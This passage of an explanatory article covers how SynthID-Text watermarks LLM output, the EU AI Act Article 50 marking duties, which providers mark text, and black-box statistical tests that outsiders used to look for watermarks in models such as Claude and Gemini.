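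p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G),

where g(x) is the token's value and G is the total probability of all tokens with value 1. Averaged over all ways of assigning the values, g(x) and G are both 1/2, so the token keeps its original probability.

Suppose two words have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The unlikely word's probability falls to 0.01 if only the likelier word has value 1, and rises to 0.19 if only the unlikely word does. The average is its original 0.1. With three candidates per match, the two probabilities would be 0.001 and 0.271, which average 0.136, so the unlikely word would appear too often.

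*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that tournaments with two candidates per match preserve the distribution, however many layers they have. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary mode, which changes the distribution to strengthen the signal.

The guarantee requires new random values for each token, but the values repeat whenever the same few preceding tokens recur. SynthID-Text therefore marks a token only the first time its context occurs. If the operator remembers contexts across K answers, the watermark preserves the joint distribution of those K answers. An operator who remembered every context forever would in principle have an undetectable watermark, assuming the keyed function looks random. But each common phrase could then carry the mark only once, and all the operator's servers would have to share a growing list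 of past contexts.

The public implementation of SynthID-Text starts each answer with an empty memory. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that with one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike than they would otherwise be. This implementation is distortion-free for single answers, but not undetectable.

The simplest detector averages the values of the tokens in the text. In unmarked text the average is 1/2, which gives a known false-alarm rate. Google DeepMind also proposed a trained detector. *TextSeal* avoids it because the detector's results depend on its training texts and come with no fixed false-alarm guarantee. In the forensic evaluation, the SynthID detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) as watermarked.

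### The live comparison on Gemini

Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google found no statistically significant difference from the unmarked model. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

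This is good evidence that the watermark didn't noticeably harm ordinary answers, but Google ran the test itself and, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, published only aggregate results. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that, for prose, the watermark made no more difference than a change of random seed. On programming tasks, the share of correct solutions fell by three percentage points with one model and by too little to measure with the other. Their ability to detect the watermark in code was close to chance.

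User ratings can't show that a watermark is undetectable. Users rate single answers to their own questions, but the adversary in the definition of undetectability chooses prompts to expose the watermark and compares many answers. A watermark that reused one stored seed for every answer might get equally good ratings, even though it would be easy to expose.

### Providers and Article 50

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by United Nations University, requires providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to make the output machine-readable and detectable as artificially generated. According to Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) in *Watermarking*, the marking should be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only within the limits of technical feasibility, cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The law doesn't require the watermark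 to be undetectable.

The obligation took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so the grace period is now over. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the code calls for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Entropy measured at the start of some tuned models' answers was 0.26 bits per token, and at that rate 200 tokens have about 52 bits. That would be enough for the best possible detector at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, but a practical detector without the prompt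 would need more.

Google began watermarking text in the Gemini app and website in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). It is less clear when Google extended this to text from its API. In the 2026 developer-forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a Google representative first said that API text carried no watermark, then corrected this to say that it did. According to a later reply, the public had no tool for checking text from Google's hosted models.

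Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before the law took effect. The mark may be unreliable for six older models if a developer changes the sampling settings. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, news organisations, researchers and some other groups. The company warns that heavy editing, paraphrase or translation may remove the mark, and very short texts may not carry a detectable one.

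OpenAI has also described how it plans to comply, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that the company's marking efforts focused on images and audio. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons included that the watermark was easy to remove, that even a low error rate would cause many false accusations at scale, and that it would burden non-native speakers who rely on AI to help them write. A company that signs the code may not yet mark text. *ByteMark* (2026) names only Gemini and Claude as services with token-level watermarks.

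Outsiders can't verify some of the most important claims about these systems. Anthropic states that its watermark contains no information about users. But an operator could give each customer a different key and identify the customer behind a text by finding the key that matches it, with no change visible to readers. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside experiment could distinguish this from a single shared key, so only an audit of how the company manages its keys could verify the claim.

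### Looking for a watermark without the key

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, developed three tests that need only ordinary access to a chatbot. Each looks for a side effect of a different family of schemes:

- **Preferences that depend on the preceding words.** The model completes a sentence that ends in a repeated digit by choosing one of four fruits. A watermark computed from the last few tokens will favour different fruits after different digits, however the sentence begins. Ten openings, nine digits and 100 samples per combination make 9,000 answers.
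- **Too little variety.** The test requests 1,000 answers of 50 tokens to the same prompt. A watermark with 2,048 starting places in its key would produce only about 791 different answers, on average.
- **Memory of earlier contexts.** Some schemes stop marking when a context recurs. The test compares 75 choices made after a repeated context with 75 made after a new one.

Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that the three tests cost under $3, $0.30 and $0.10 on average. The tests nearly always identified the right family of watermark on seven open models that the researchers had watermarked themselves. They detected no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, none of which had a confirmed watermark in the version tested. These services could still have used a scheme that the tests don't cover.

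The tests show that distortion-freeness gives little protection against detection through repeated requests. Two of them detect schemes designed to preserve the model's distribution. Gloaguen and colleagues considered the undetectable scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir not yet practical, but they tested a variant of Gumbel-max that uses the same idea of waiting for enough entropy. The variant was harder to detect but gave a weaker watermark signal.

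Outsiders may also want to know whether a particular text is watermarked. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*. It uses a substitute model to compare the text with watermarked output, and they report that it worked well on a range of research schemes. No such method could work efficiently against a truly undetectable watermark.

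After Anthropic's announcement, researchers could test a live service that its provider said was watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied the first of the three tests to Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The test detected no watermark in any of ten initial set-ups.

Experiments on an open model suggested a possible reason. The test has the model copy digits from the prompt. If the watermarking program treats contexts in the prompt as already seen, it leaves the next word unmarked, and that is the word the test measures. The watermark remains active in the rest of the text. Desyatirikov doesn't know whether Anthropic's version works this way.

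A redesigned test gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without spaces, so that the context would be new, and only the last digit varied. Across 4,965 answers from Fable, changing that digit shifted the average share of the most common fruit by up to 57 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no watermark at the time, the largest shifts were 7 and 12 points.

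However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had planned in advance, so the verdict under that plan was "inconclusive". Qwen3-8B, an unmarked open model, also showed a 59-point shift on 40-digit numbers, so a large shift can arise without a watermark.

Desyatirikov got better evidence in November by repeating the test with the same prompts after Anthropic had added watermarks to the two comparison models. Neither model refused any of the prompts. Sonnet 5's largest shift rose from 12 to 47 points, and its preferences varied with the last digit in much the same way as Fable's (a correlation of 0.86). Two newer watermarked models showed a similar pattern. But Haiku 4.5 changed little, although Anthropic listed it as watermarked too.

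Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift, but had no access to Anthropic's detector to check whether the answers were marked. If that explanation is right, an outsider can find traces of Claude's watermark with a few thousand well-chosen requests. This would be consistent with the theorems about SynthID-Text, which guarantee an unchanged distribution only over a limited number of answers and don't rule out detection by someone who can keep asking. A test that finds nothing doesn't prove that a watermark is undetectable, because a better test might find it.
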